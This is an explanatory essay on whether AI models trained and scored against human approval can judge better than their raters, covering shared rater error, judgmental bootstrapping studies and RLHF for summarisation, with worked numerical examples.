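# Benchmarks scored by human judgment, and whether models can gain judgment of their own from human approval

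## What a score against human judgment can and cannot show

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which developers measure an AI model. The answers it counts as correct are its ground truth. Many benchmarks come with an answer key, so a sum can be marked right or wrong and a program can be tested. There is no answer key for whether one research proposal is better than another, or whether a philosophical argument succeeds, so developers ask people and treat their verdicts as the ground truth. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) openly accept that human judgment has to serve as ground truth for the AI safety research tasks that are hardest to verify.

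Approval is any human verdict that serves as the target in this way, whether a rating, a preference between two outputs, a vote or a citation. Developers use it in training as well as in testing. Since they cannot ask people about every output, they often train a reward model to predict human approval and use its predictions in place of the raters' verdicts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model or the raters score more highly. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) points out that the model then learns from how people rate answers rather than by imitating what they write, and that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced.

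A sceptic would argue that higher scores on such tasks do not show that a model has acquired good judgment, though developers may want to conclude that they do.

### The argument in steps

1. For a task without an answer key, approval defines the target. An output is good, or a verdict correct, if the approvers say so.
2. Training changes the model so that it produces what people approve, or predicts what they will approve, more reliably than before.
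3. Testing compares the model with approval again, perhaps from different people.
4. A gain in score is therefore a gain in matching approval.
5. Approvers can share a mistake. Where they do, a model that repeats the mistake gains points and a model that avoids it loses them.
6. A rising score therefore does not establish that the model judges well, and it cannot establish that the model judges better than its approvers do collectively.

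The first four steps describe a procedure and contain little to dispute. The fifth is a claim about people, and the more often it holds, the stronger the argument. Using new raters for the test (step 3) gives some protection, because having learned one person's habits doesn't help a model there, but it doesn't protect against mistakes that the old and new raters share.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Their concern is with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, where they hold that human approval "does not indicate correctness". People judge some other fuzzy tasks well,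 such as whether a picture shows a bus, even though they find it hard to specify what makes it a picture of a bus. The paper adds that training can make the problem worse, because feedback from reviewers removes the errors they notice and leaves errors concentrated among those they tend to miss.

The quoted phrase is too strong if taken literally. Where approvers do better than chance, their approval is some evidence of correctness, and a model that moves from random answers towards theirs has very probably improved. The argument needs only the weaker premise that approval misleads on the questions where approvers share an error.

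### Targets that approval defines

Step 5 assumes that approvers can be wrong, but for some targets they cannot be, at least as a group. Cunningham's example is the meaning of a sentence, which is roughly what the average reader takes it to mean. What people enjoy is another example. If a representative audience finds a joke funny, no further fact could show that it isn't. A model that perfectly predicts the audience's reaction therefore has nothing more to learn about whether the joke is funny, and the sceptical argument does not apply to it.

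For other targets, approval is only evidence of correctness. The validity of a proof does not depend on what its referees thought, and the accuracy of a forecast depends on what happens. The same can be true of labelling tasks. Cunningham observes that people may see a dog in a photograph that contains none, and suggests testing image models on newly taken photographs, where the photographer knows what was in front of the camera. The photographer's knowledge is an outside check, meaning evidence of correctness that does not depend on the approvers' opinion. An experiment's result, a proof, or an answer key hidden from the raters can also be an outside check.

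A single rating often settles one question and gives only evidence on another. When readers rate a popular science article, their ratings settle whether they found it clear but are weak evidence of whether it is accurate. Ratings of research proposals serve more as evidence, because a proposal's promise depends partly on what would happen if somebody carried it out. It also matters who does the rating. Ordinary readers determine what a notice conveys to ordinary readers, even if a lawyer interprets it differently.

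The rest of the analysis concerns targets for which approval is only evidence.

### Rater noise and systematic rater error

Raters make two kinds of error, and how much a model can learn from raters depends on which kind they make. Rater noise is random variation between raters, or in one rater over time, such as when someone misreads a line or is tired by the fortieth item. Systematic rater error is error that raters share.

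Suppose that people rate something on a numerical scale, that every rater has the same bias b, and that each adds independent noise with variance s². The expected squared error is b² + s² for one rater and b² + s²/n for the average of n raters. Adding raters therefore shrinks the noise term toward zero but doesn't change the bias term. A model that learns the typical answer from thousands of ratings also has less noise than a single rater, but it has the same bias.

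Bowkis and colleagues give a historical case of shared error among experts. Physicists of the 19th century widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. It took outside checks, the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905, to make them give it up. If someone had built a benchmark of physical judgment from physicists' votes in 1880, a model that denied the aether would have lost a point on that question, however many physicists had voted.

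Raters' credentials are a poor guide to how often they err. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, Amazon's account of its own fact-checking work, describes a study in which specialists with doctoral-level training verified claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. On claims whose answers the team already knew, mixed in with the rest, the specialists working unaided were right 60.8% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of a different procedure, in which an AI fact checker that disagreed with a recorded answer had to submit evidence and an auditor compared the two cases. Without the known answers, the team could have measured how often the specialists agreed with each other, but not how often they were right. The 60.8% figure alone does not distinguish random errors from shared ones, so a second opinion might have corrected many of the mistakes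 or repeated them.

### Three claims about a model

People who report a high score against human judgment may have any of these claims in mind:

- The model matches a typical approver.
- The model is more accurate than any single approver.
- The model is right where the approvers as a group are wrong.

An agreement score is direct evidence of whether the model matches a typical approver. The natural comparison is the rate at which one approver agrees with another.

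Agreement with a group shows that a model is more accurate than any single approver only if the group's pooled answer is more accurate than each member's. This holds if the members are about equally good and their answers differ mainly because of noise. It can fail if one member is much better than the rest, since that person's departures from the consensus will often be corrections. Cunningham formally defines several grades of "superhuman" performance, including a smaller error than the average person's, the pooled answer's, and the best individual's. He notes that the last two have no fixed order, since the best individual may do better or worse than the pool. He thinks imitation can plausibly reach all of these grades by removing noise and combining expertise. He reserves "super-strong" for a model that beats, on each question, whichever person answers that question best, and he thinks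 this would take something more, such as better prior assumptions about how the world is structured.

An agreement score cannot support the claim that a model is right where the approvers as a group are wrong, because it counts the right answers to those questions as mistakes. A model with this ability scores lower than the same model without it, and the loss is easy to calculate in a simple case.

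### A worked example with invented numbers

Raters look at pairs of research proposals and pick the better one in each. Let two raters agree on 77% of pairs, which happens to be the agreement that Baig and colleagues estimated for their benchmark; every other number here is made up. On each pair there is a consensus, the choice that most raters in the wider group would make, and each rater matches it independently with probability p. Two raters agree if both match the consensus or both depart from it, so

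p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, which gives p ≈ 0.87.

Now suppose the consensus is wrong on 20% of pairs, and raters agree with it as often on those pairs as on the rest. Three judges take the test: a model that copies the consensus, another rater from the same group, and a model that is always right.

If the benchmark uses one rater's labels, the copying model scores 87%, because it matches the label whenever that rater followed the consensus. The other rater scores 77%. The model that is always right scores about 72% (0.8 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.13). It matches the label 87% of the time on the 80% of pairs where the consensus is correct, but only 13% of the time on the other 20%, where the label is right only if the rater disagreed with the consensus. By the same calculation, an individual rater is right about 72% of the time.

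| Scored against | Model that copies the consensus | Another rater | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's labels | 87% | 77% | 72% |
| Majority of three raters | 95% | 83% | 77% |
| Majority of five raters | 98% | 85% | 79% |
| The truth | 80% | 72% | 100% |

A model that copies the consensus is right on 80% of pairs, while the individual rater is right on 72%. A model trained on approval can therefore be more accurate than the people who supplied it. But the gain comes entirely from removing noise, and copying the consensus cannot raise accuracy above 80%.

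The benchmark also ranks the best judge last. Collecting more labels increases the copying model's lead over the perfect one, from 15 points with one rater to 19 with the majority of five, because the extra raters reduce noise but not the error they share. The problem also affects imperfect models. If the copying model learned to correct a quarter of the consensus's mistakes, its accuracy would rise from 80% to 85%, but its score against one rater would fall from 87% to about 83%, so a developer who selected models by score would discard the improvement. Cunningham similarly says that, with human-labeled benchmarks, we would not know when computers surpass us.

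The result depends on the error rate assumed for the consensus. If the consensus is wrong on 13% of pairs, which is also how often a rater departs from it, the perfect model would score 77%, the same as another rater. At a lower error rate, the perfect model would score higher than the rater but still lower than the copying model, unless the consensus made no mistakes. If the consensus were wrong on more than half of pairs, copying it would be less accurate than judging like an individual rater. Real raters probably depart from the consensus more often where it is wrong, so the perfect model would lose fewer points for disagreeing with it there.

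### The agreement ceiling

The agreement ceiling is the highest score a model could be expected to reach against noisy human labels. In the example, the ceiling against one rater's labels is 87%, unless the model has learned that rater's personal habits. Many researchers have assumed that a model cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other, which would make the ceiling 77%. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found this assumption in journal articles, university lectures and the slides of well-known textbook authors, and set out to refute it by simulation.

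In one simulation, two artificial annotators put items into one of two classes at random, with a probability that depended on a single variable. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of these labels, half from each annotator, and then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators matched each other with an average F1 of 0.58, and the model matched the annotators with an average of 0.67. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases a judge finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct. The model scored higher because it always chose the more likely class, while the annotators' labels varied by chance.

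Richie and colleagues then made the annotators differ systematically, with one more inclined than the other to call an item positive. The model's advantage grew because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. It lost the advantage mainly when it lacked a variable the annotators relied on heavily, or when its own answers were noisy too. The simulations show that a model can exceed the agreement between people by being more consistent. Whether it is more often right remains open, because the simulations contain only the annotators' tendencies and no true labels.

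### How noisy labels hide differences between judges

Shared error can put judges in the wrong order, whereas noise makes good and bad judges look alike. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of noise with a simple coin-toss model. An expert who agrees with colleagues with probability p has an expected accuracy of p against the majority label. If p is 0.9, the expert has a 99% chance of matching that label on at least 80 of 100 items. If p is 0.6, the chance is below 2 in 100,000, however skilled the expert is. Someone guessing between two options has an expected accuracy of 50% in both cases, so the expert's expected lead shrinks from 40 points to 10.

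The test used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each labelled for several findings and three other radiologists had also read. Where all five agreed, the other three's accuracy averaged 95%. Where the five split three to two, it fell to 63%, close to the 60% that the coin-toss model predicts. For one finding, medical support devices, the radiologists' F1 was 0.98 on the unanimous images, more than 22 points above Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On the images with a three-to-two split, it was 0.72, about 4 points below the AI models. A single average over all images would have obscured a large gap in skill. Earlier studies of the same collection had reported nearly equal F1 scores, 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists.

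Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement and giving most weight to the items on which experts agree. This is sound advice for dealing with noise, but it doesn't address systematic error, because their model assumes the majority label is correct. If radiologists share a misreading, they will tend to agree on the wrong label for the affected images, and a model that reads those images correctly will lose points in the group that looks most trustworthy.

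### What it takes to infer accuracy from agreement

We can draw conclusions about accuracy from agreement alone if we make certain assumptions about the errors. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) identifies those assumptions. It supposes that each item has a true label that nobody observes, and it distinguishes agreement with human labels from accuracy against the true ones.

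Their first result is an upper limit on the raters' accuracy, based on how often they agree. Two raters who are both right must agree, so a low rate of agreement rules out high accuracy. If one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the raters' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement, or about 88% for 77% agreement. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because raters who make the same mistake also agree. In the invented example, this leaves the raters' accuracy at 72%, well below the limit.

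The second result is that the model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the majority label. If this lower bound for the model exceeds the upper bound for the raters, the model is more accurate than the average rater. Xu and colleagues applied the test to 10,000 sentence pairs in which people had marked whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The raters' upper bound, estimated from how often different raters agreed, was 0.879. The best model's agreement was 0.919, which gave more than 99.9% confidence that it had surpassed the average rater. But human approval comes close to defining what a sentence means, so beating the average rater on this task means only that the model's labels are less noisy.

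The lower bound for the model holds only if, on items where the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular false one. Xu and colleagues call this assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it. With two options, the model must be right at least half the time on the items where the approvers as a group are wrong, and a model that has learned the consensus from human labels may do far worse than guessing on those items. In the example, the model that copies the consensus is never right on those pairs. Its agreement with the consensus on 100% of pairs would put its accuracy at 100%, but its true accuracy is 80%.

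The assumption held when Xu and colleagues tested it on images of coloured shapes, where the true label could be found by counting. On the harder of the two tasks, when the majority of raters was wrong, the weaker model was right 58% of the time and the stronger one 89%. Those models had apparently learned from generated images with known contents, so they could not pick up the raters' errors. Xu and colleagues advise users of their method to collect some true labels and check the assumption on their own task. This takes a few minutes of counting for coloured shapes, but for a research proposal it may require carrying out the research.

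## Statistical models of a judge that outperform the judge

Bootstrapping means reaching better judgment than the people whose approval supplied the training signal. The oldest evidence that this is possible comes from psychology, where the model is usually just a weighted sum. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes the method. A researcher collects an expert's forecasts, regresses them on the information the expert used, and then uses the resulting formula in the expert's place. The regression weights each piece of information so that the sum comes as close as possible to the expert's verdicts. The fitting does not use actual outcomes, so the formula learns from approval alone, but it usually performs slightly better than the expert.

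### Diagnosing patients from a personality test

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried the method on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis and had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that yields a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated each patient from the profile on an 11-step scale, from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the ratings and the formulas' outputs with the diagnoses.

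Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation between ratings and the diagnosis, which is 0 when the two have no linear relation and 1 when the ratings track the diagnosis perfectly. The clinicians averaged 0.28, with a range from 0.14 to 0.39. Their formulas averaged 0.31, and 25 of the 29 were more accurate than the clinician they were modeled on. The formulas also tended to do better on new patients. When Goldberg fitted them to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, they were more accurate than the clinicians in 86% of the comparisons. The figure was still 72% when he fitted them to only a tenth of the profiles.

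The gain was small, and other methods did better. Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings gave 0.35, and a formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves gave 0.46. A formula fitted to the averaged ratings gave 0.33, slightly less than the averaged ratings themselves, because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

### Admitting graduate students

*A case study of graduate admissions* (Dawes, 1971) found that the admissions committee of the University of Oregon's psychology department predicted students' success less well than two of the conventional measures did alone. Dawes gives the details in a later review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In spring 1969, faculty members rated 111 students who had entered the department between 1964 and 1967, on a five-point scale from dropping out in academic difficulty to outstanding. The committee's original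 ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's. A formula fitted to predict the committee's ratings from test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.25 with the faculty's ratings.

These figures are much less certain than Goldberg's. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use its ratings for only 23 of the students. A correlation from 23 cases has a standard error of about 0.2, more than three times the difference between the committee and its formula.

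The outside check is weaker too, because the later ratings are also human judgments from the same department. Faculty members who had taught a student for years knew more about that student than the committee had. But if the department undervalued some kind of student both at admission and afterwards, this would count as accuracy in the study. Dawes wanted to predict faculty opinion partly because it largely determined what job a graduate got. Faculty approval is the right target for that purpose, but it is only evidence of who will become a good psychologist.

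### The lens model equation

Psychologists explain the formula's advantage with the lens model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

The pieces of information available to the judge, such as the 11 test scores, are called cues. The symbols are all correlations:

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome.
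- R_e is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues, so it measures how far a weighted sum can predict the outcome at all.
- R_s is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them. It is high if the judge applies a weighted sum consistently.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, and measures how close the judge's policy is to the best one.
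- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge notices something valid that no weighted sum captures.

The formula fitted to the judge has an accuracy r_m of G · R_e. Subtracting the judge's accuracy gives the gain:

r_m − r_a = G · R_e · (1 − R_s) − C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

For Goldberg's typical clinician, G was 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The clinician's accuracy is 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, plus 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05, for a total of 0.29. The reported average is 0.28, and the difference is due to rounding. Departing from the weighted sum lowers the clinician's accuracy by 0.07 and raises it by 0.05, so the formula is slightly more accurate.

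With these values of G, R_e and R_s, the formula is more accurate than the judge as long as C is below about 0.13. For the averaged ratings, R_s rises to 0.89, and the formula is more accurate only if C is below 0.09. C was 0.13, so the formula was less accurate than the averaged ratings. The formula discards everything that a weighted sum cannot express, including both noise and valid insight. Averaging has already removed the noise, so discarding the rest improves accuracy less.

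The formula keeps the judge's policy, so it leaves G unchanged. If the clinician had weighted the scores perfectly, G would be 1 and the formula's accuracy would be 0.46. Making the typical clinician consistent adds about 0.03, and correcting the weights would add another 0.15. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

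### How much of the gain is the expert's knowledge

In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the mathematics with results from many studies. He concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can use it "blindly" where they have no outcomes. The studies, however, covered tasks where researchers did have outcomes. Applying his conclusion to a task without them means assuming that its judges have similar values of G, R_s and C, and we cannot measure G and C without outcomes.

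In 1971, Dawes had explained the gain by saying that experts follow valid principles but apply them unevenly, and that a formula extracts the principles. This works, he wrote, as long as their departures from the principles are not systematically related to the information in front of them. A year later, Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, quoted this explanation and added "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to try formulas with random weights. The only thing fixed in advance was the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. The assistant generated 10,000 such formulas for each task. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and the correlations with the outcome, as Dawes later reported them, were:

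| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings (Oregon admissions) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
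| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The formulas fitted to judges beat the judges on all five tasks. But random weights did even better on three of them, and equal weights did best on all five. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from consistently applying any weighted sum in which each cue has the correct sign, and little from the importance that the experts gave to each cue.

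Wrong weights do little harm to a model's accuracy because weighted sums of the same cues tend to be correlated. Suppose the best formula gives cue X twice the weight of cue Y, and an expert does the reverse. If the cues are uncorrelated and vary equally, the two sums still have a correlation of 0.80. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as test scores and grades might, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. Getting a cue's direction wrong is far more serious. If the best formula is X + Y and the expert uses X − Y, the correlation between the sums is zero, and a model of the expert is useless no matter how consistent it is.

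Experts still contributed to the random formulas, because someone had to choose the cues and know whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes thinks people are good at this and bad at combining the cues. He cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression of survival on the recorded features did. The features therefore held information that the ratings missed, and extracting it required data on survival. A formula fitted to the severity ratings would not have been enough. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, a meta-analysis by Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), puts the gain from such a formula at −0.01.

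### Results from later studies

The formula's small advantage over the judge has held up on average, with many exceptions. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) reviewed lens model studies covering 249 task environments and about five decades. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann, the review's results agreed with Camerer's, but the success of bootstrapping varied widely from task to task. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's own list of 39 results from medicine, business, education and psychology, the formula did better in 28, the judge did better in 10, and one was a tie. The median gain from using the formula was 0.04. They found no clear evidence that the gain depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts or novices.

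Whether a model outperforms the judge can depend on details of the fitting. In one disputed case, Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and formulas fitted to their predictions were right about 72%. When Goldberg rescaled some of the financial ratios that had badly skewed distributions, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they modeled. Dawes points out that a simple ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% of the firms correctly.

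### Five ways an imitator can do better

The clinical formulas outperform the judge mainly because they are more consistent, but a model that learns from many people may have other advantages. Cunningham describes five mechanisms, which he calls noise, specialization, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. Only some of them can correct an error that everyone shares.

Removing noise cannot do this, for the reasons already given, and neither can specialization. People tend to write about what they know, so a language model trained on their writing answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. This corrects mistakes that most people make and specialists avoid. But the model also answers questions about astrology like an astrologer, and it may do worse than an average person on subjects where the people who write the most are the worst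 informed.

Interpolation combines what different people know into an answer that none of them has. Suppose a machine's output is 10 with two switches off. One person has seen it fall to 6 when only the first switch is on, and another has seen it fall to 4 when only the second is on. Neither has seen what happens with both on. A model that learns from both people and adds the two effects predicts 10 − 4 − 6 = 0. If the effects do add up, this prediction is correct, even though everyone else might guess wrongly. Interpolation can therefore correct an error that people share because each lacks part of the evidence, but it fails if the separate pieces of evidence are wrong in the same way.

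It also depends on people recording only what they have observed. Cunningham conjectures that if both people also wrote down guesses about everything else, the model would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person knew about. This is a concern when models learn from human approval, because raters often judge items outside their expertise.

Priors are the assumptions a learner uses to extend a pattern beyond the data. A model with better priors than people could find cycles in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham adds that the model's answer would depend on the wording of the question. If we asked where Venus will be on a given date, the model might repeat the astronomers' mistaken theory, but if we asked it to complete a record of an observation, it might give the right position. The records contain facts about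 the sky. Training data made up only of the astronomers' verdicts would contain their mistakes, and better priors would help only if those mistakes did not fit the pattern the model expected.

Something like this may have happened with Goldberg's formulas, which in effect rely on the assumption that the truth is close to a weighted sum. In one sample of 42 patients, the clinicians' averaged ratings had an accuracy of 0.19, and the formula fitted to them had an accuracy of 0.30. C was −0.28, which means that the group's departures from a weighted sum tended to be wrong. The formula couldn't express those departures, so it removed an error that many of the clinicians shared. In another sample, of 181 patients, C was 0.33, and the same restriction lowered accuracy from 0.26 to 0.15. With only 42 patients, the first result may owe a good deal to chance. In either sample, researchers could tell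 whether the assumption had helped only by checking the diagnoses.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use to make judgments but cannot put into words. A model that has learned to predict their judgments can be used to search for the output they would rate most highly, even if none of them could have produced or described it. This can overcome mistakes in people's explicit beliefs, provided that they judge particular cases well. If their judgments share an error, the search will favour outputs that they overrate because of it.

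### Four grades of "superhuman"

The mechanisms lead to different grades of performance, which Cunningham defines by squared error. Let a be the correct answer and âᵢ the answer of person i, out of m people. A model reaches a grade if its expected squared error is no larger than the quantity in the third column. The last column gives the nearest equivalent among Goldberg's clinicians, which is measured by correlation, so higher is better.

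| Grade | The model must do at least as well as | Expected squared error to match | Goldberg's clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | People on average | (1/m) Σ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 0.28 |
| Medium | Their averaged answer | E[(a − (1/m) Σ âᵢ)²] | 0.35 |
| Strong | The best single person | minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 0.39 |
| Super-strong | Whoever is closest on each question | E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²] | Not reported |

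Cunningham thinks that only three of the five mechanisms, interpolation, better priors and tacit knowledge, could take a model to the fourth grade. A model could reach any of the grades without correcting an error that everyone shares, since it could match whoever comes closest on each question and still be wrong wherever everyone is wrong.

The typical clinical formula, at 0.31, reaches only the weak grade. The best of the 29 reached 0.43 and beat every clinician, though it was modeled on only the third most accurate of them. Goldberg looked for but did not find a way to identify such a formula without using the diagnoses. A clinician's predictability was unrelated to accuracy. Formulas for clinicians who resembled the group performed about as well as the group, while formulas for those who differed from it were either much better or much worse.

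### Why the diagnoses mattered

Goldberg could tell that the formulas' departures from the clinicians were, on balance, improvements because the hospitals had diagnosed the patients separately from the 29 judges and with fuller information. With only the clinicians' ratings, he would have had to score each formula by its agreement with the clinician it imitated. The typical formula would have scored 0.77 and the clinician, compared with his own ratings, a perfect 1, so the formula would have looked like a flawed copy.

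Clinicians still made the diagnoses, however, and Goldberg marks only three of the seven samples as "uncontaminated", which in psychological testing normally means that the people who made the diagnosis had not used the test result. If hospital staff did use the profiles in the other four samples, a formula could have scored better there by reproducing the way clinicians generally read a profile, including any mistakes they share. In the three uncontaminated samples, which contain 300 patients in total, the formulas beat the typical clinician in the two smaller samples and lost in the largest. When the results are weighted by number of patients, the clinicians come out slightly ahead, by about 0.02.

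Goldberg's study is therefore weaker evidence than its overall figures suggest, but other studies also support bootstrapping. In the ellipse experiment, the experimenters had set the correct values themselves, and the formulas still outperformed the judges. Kaufmann and Wittmann also found that bootstrapping worked better in studies with an objective outcome than in those that used a test score or somebody's opinion. We would expect the opposite if the formulas had gained only by matching the views of other experts.

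## Summaries trained on human comparisons

The formulas fitted to clinicians only gave verdicts on patients, but in RLHF, developers use a model of people's verdicts to train a second model, which produces the work being judged. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI used this procedure to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Those models are small and old by current standards, but the paper documents every step. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes the same sequence as the basic template that developers still use.

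### Collecting comparisons

The data came from 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote it. Stiennon and colleagues added summaries from several of their own models, then showed paid labellers two summaries of a post at a time and asked which was better. A good summary had to convey the post faithfully to somebody who could read only the summary, so labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons.

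In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers approved summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. *Fine-tuning GPT-2* reports that the team often noticed a fall in data quality only after training had finished. In the new project, the researchers trained the labellers, gave them regular feedback and kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough. The target was therefore the researchers' own judgment, which the labellers learned to reproduce.

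The labels were still noisy. Two labellers agreed on 72% of pairs, and two researchers on 73%. When researchers discussed the pairs, their agreement rose to about 95%, perhaps because discussion exposed oversights or made people conform. The majority of three labellers matched a researcher 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. The team nevertheless collected only one label for most pairs so that the labellers could cover more pairs, and relied on the reward model to average out the noise.

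### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is a language model with an extra output that gives each summary a single number, its score. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a labeller will prefer summary A to summary B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ converts any difference between them into a number from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the comparisons:

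loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 73%. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient 2.7 times as large. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same results, because only the difference matters. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

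If many labellers compared this pair and 72% of them chose A, the average loss would be lowest at a score difference of log(0.72/0.28), or 0.94. The difference between two scores thus reflects how often people would prefer one summary to the other, not how much better that summary is or whether the majority is right. If everyone finds A very slightly better, the difference should still be large.

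The larger of the two main reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, predicted labellers' choices about as well as another labeller could. On one set of summaries, it agreed with a labeller 71% of the time, while two labellers agreed 69% of the time and a labeller agreed with a group of at least three others 74% of the time. It was also sensitive to changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, whereas other people preferred it 76% of the time.

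### Training the summariser

The summariser starts as a model that has learned to imitate the Reddit users' own summaries. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to produce summaries with a high reward, which is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

R = r − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

In this formula, x is the post, y is the summary and r is the summary's score. The new model produces that summary with probability π(y|x), and the starting model with probability π₀(y|x). The penalty is positive if the new model is more likely than the starting model to produce the summary, and β sets the penalty's strength. Averaged over the new model's summaries, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new model differs from the starting model.

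The penalty discourages the model from repeating a single style and keeps the summaries similar to those on which the reward model was trained. In the main runs β was 0.05. The larger summariser ended at a KL divergence of 14, so its average penalty was 0.05 × 14, or 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two summaries differ in score by 0.7, people would choose the higher-scoring one about twice as often as the other. Training moved the model this far because the gain in its summaries' scores was larger than the penalty.

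### Were the summaries better than human writing?

Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, 43% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, the figure was about 70%, or about 65% after adjusting for the greater length of its summaries.

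Cunningham objects that the raters judged summaries by explicit criteria, which the human writers had no apparent incentive to meet. Those writers were addressing people who had the whole post in front of them, so a summary could serve its purpose as a joke or a nudge to reply. The model trained to imitate them had learned their goals along with their prose, so the objection also applies to the 43%.

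Another result from the same experiments supports Cunningham. On news articles, raters gave an average of 6.23 out of 7 to summaries that copied the article's first three sentences, and 5.54 to human-written ones. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where the scores differed widely. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The human summaries came from the highlights on news sites, which editors often write for readers who have already seen the headline, so the raters had applied their criteria sensibly to text written for another purpose.

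A fairer test would compare the model with people paid to write summaries that meet the raters' criteria. Stiennon and colleagues considered collecting high-quality human summaries on the scale of their comparisons, but found it too expensive. Their result shows that training on human approval can lead a model to write summaries that raters prefer to the human-written ones it first imitated. How the model would compare with people trying to please the same raters remains unknown.

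### Why recognising a good summary is easier than writing one

There is still good reason to expect human approval to produce better summaries than the demonstrators wrote, because comparing a few summaries is easier than finding a good one among the vast number possible. Suppose a writer produces an excellent summary one time in ten and can always recognise one. By choosing the best of 20 drafts, the writer would end up with an excellent summary 88% of the time, without getting any better at writing them.

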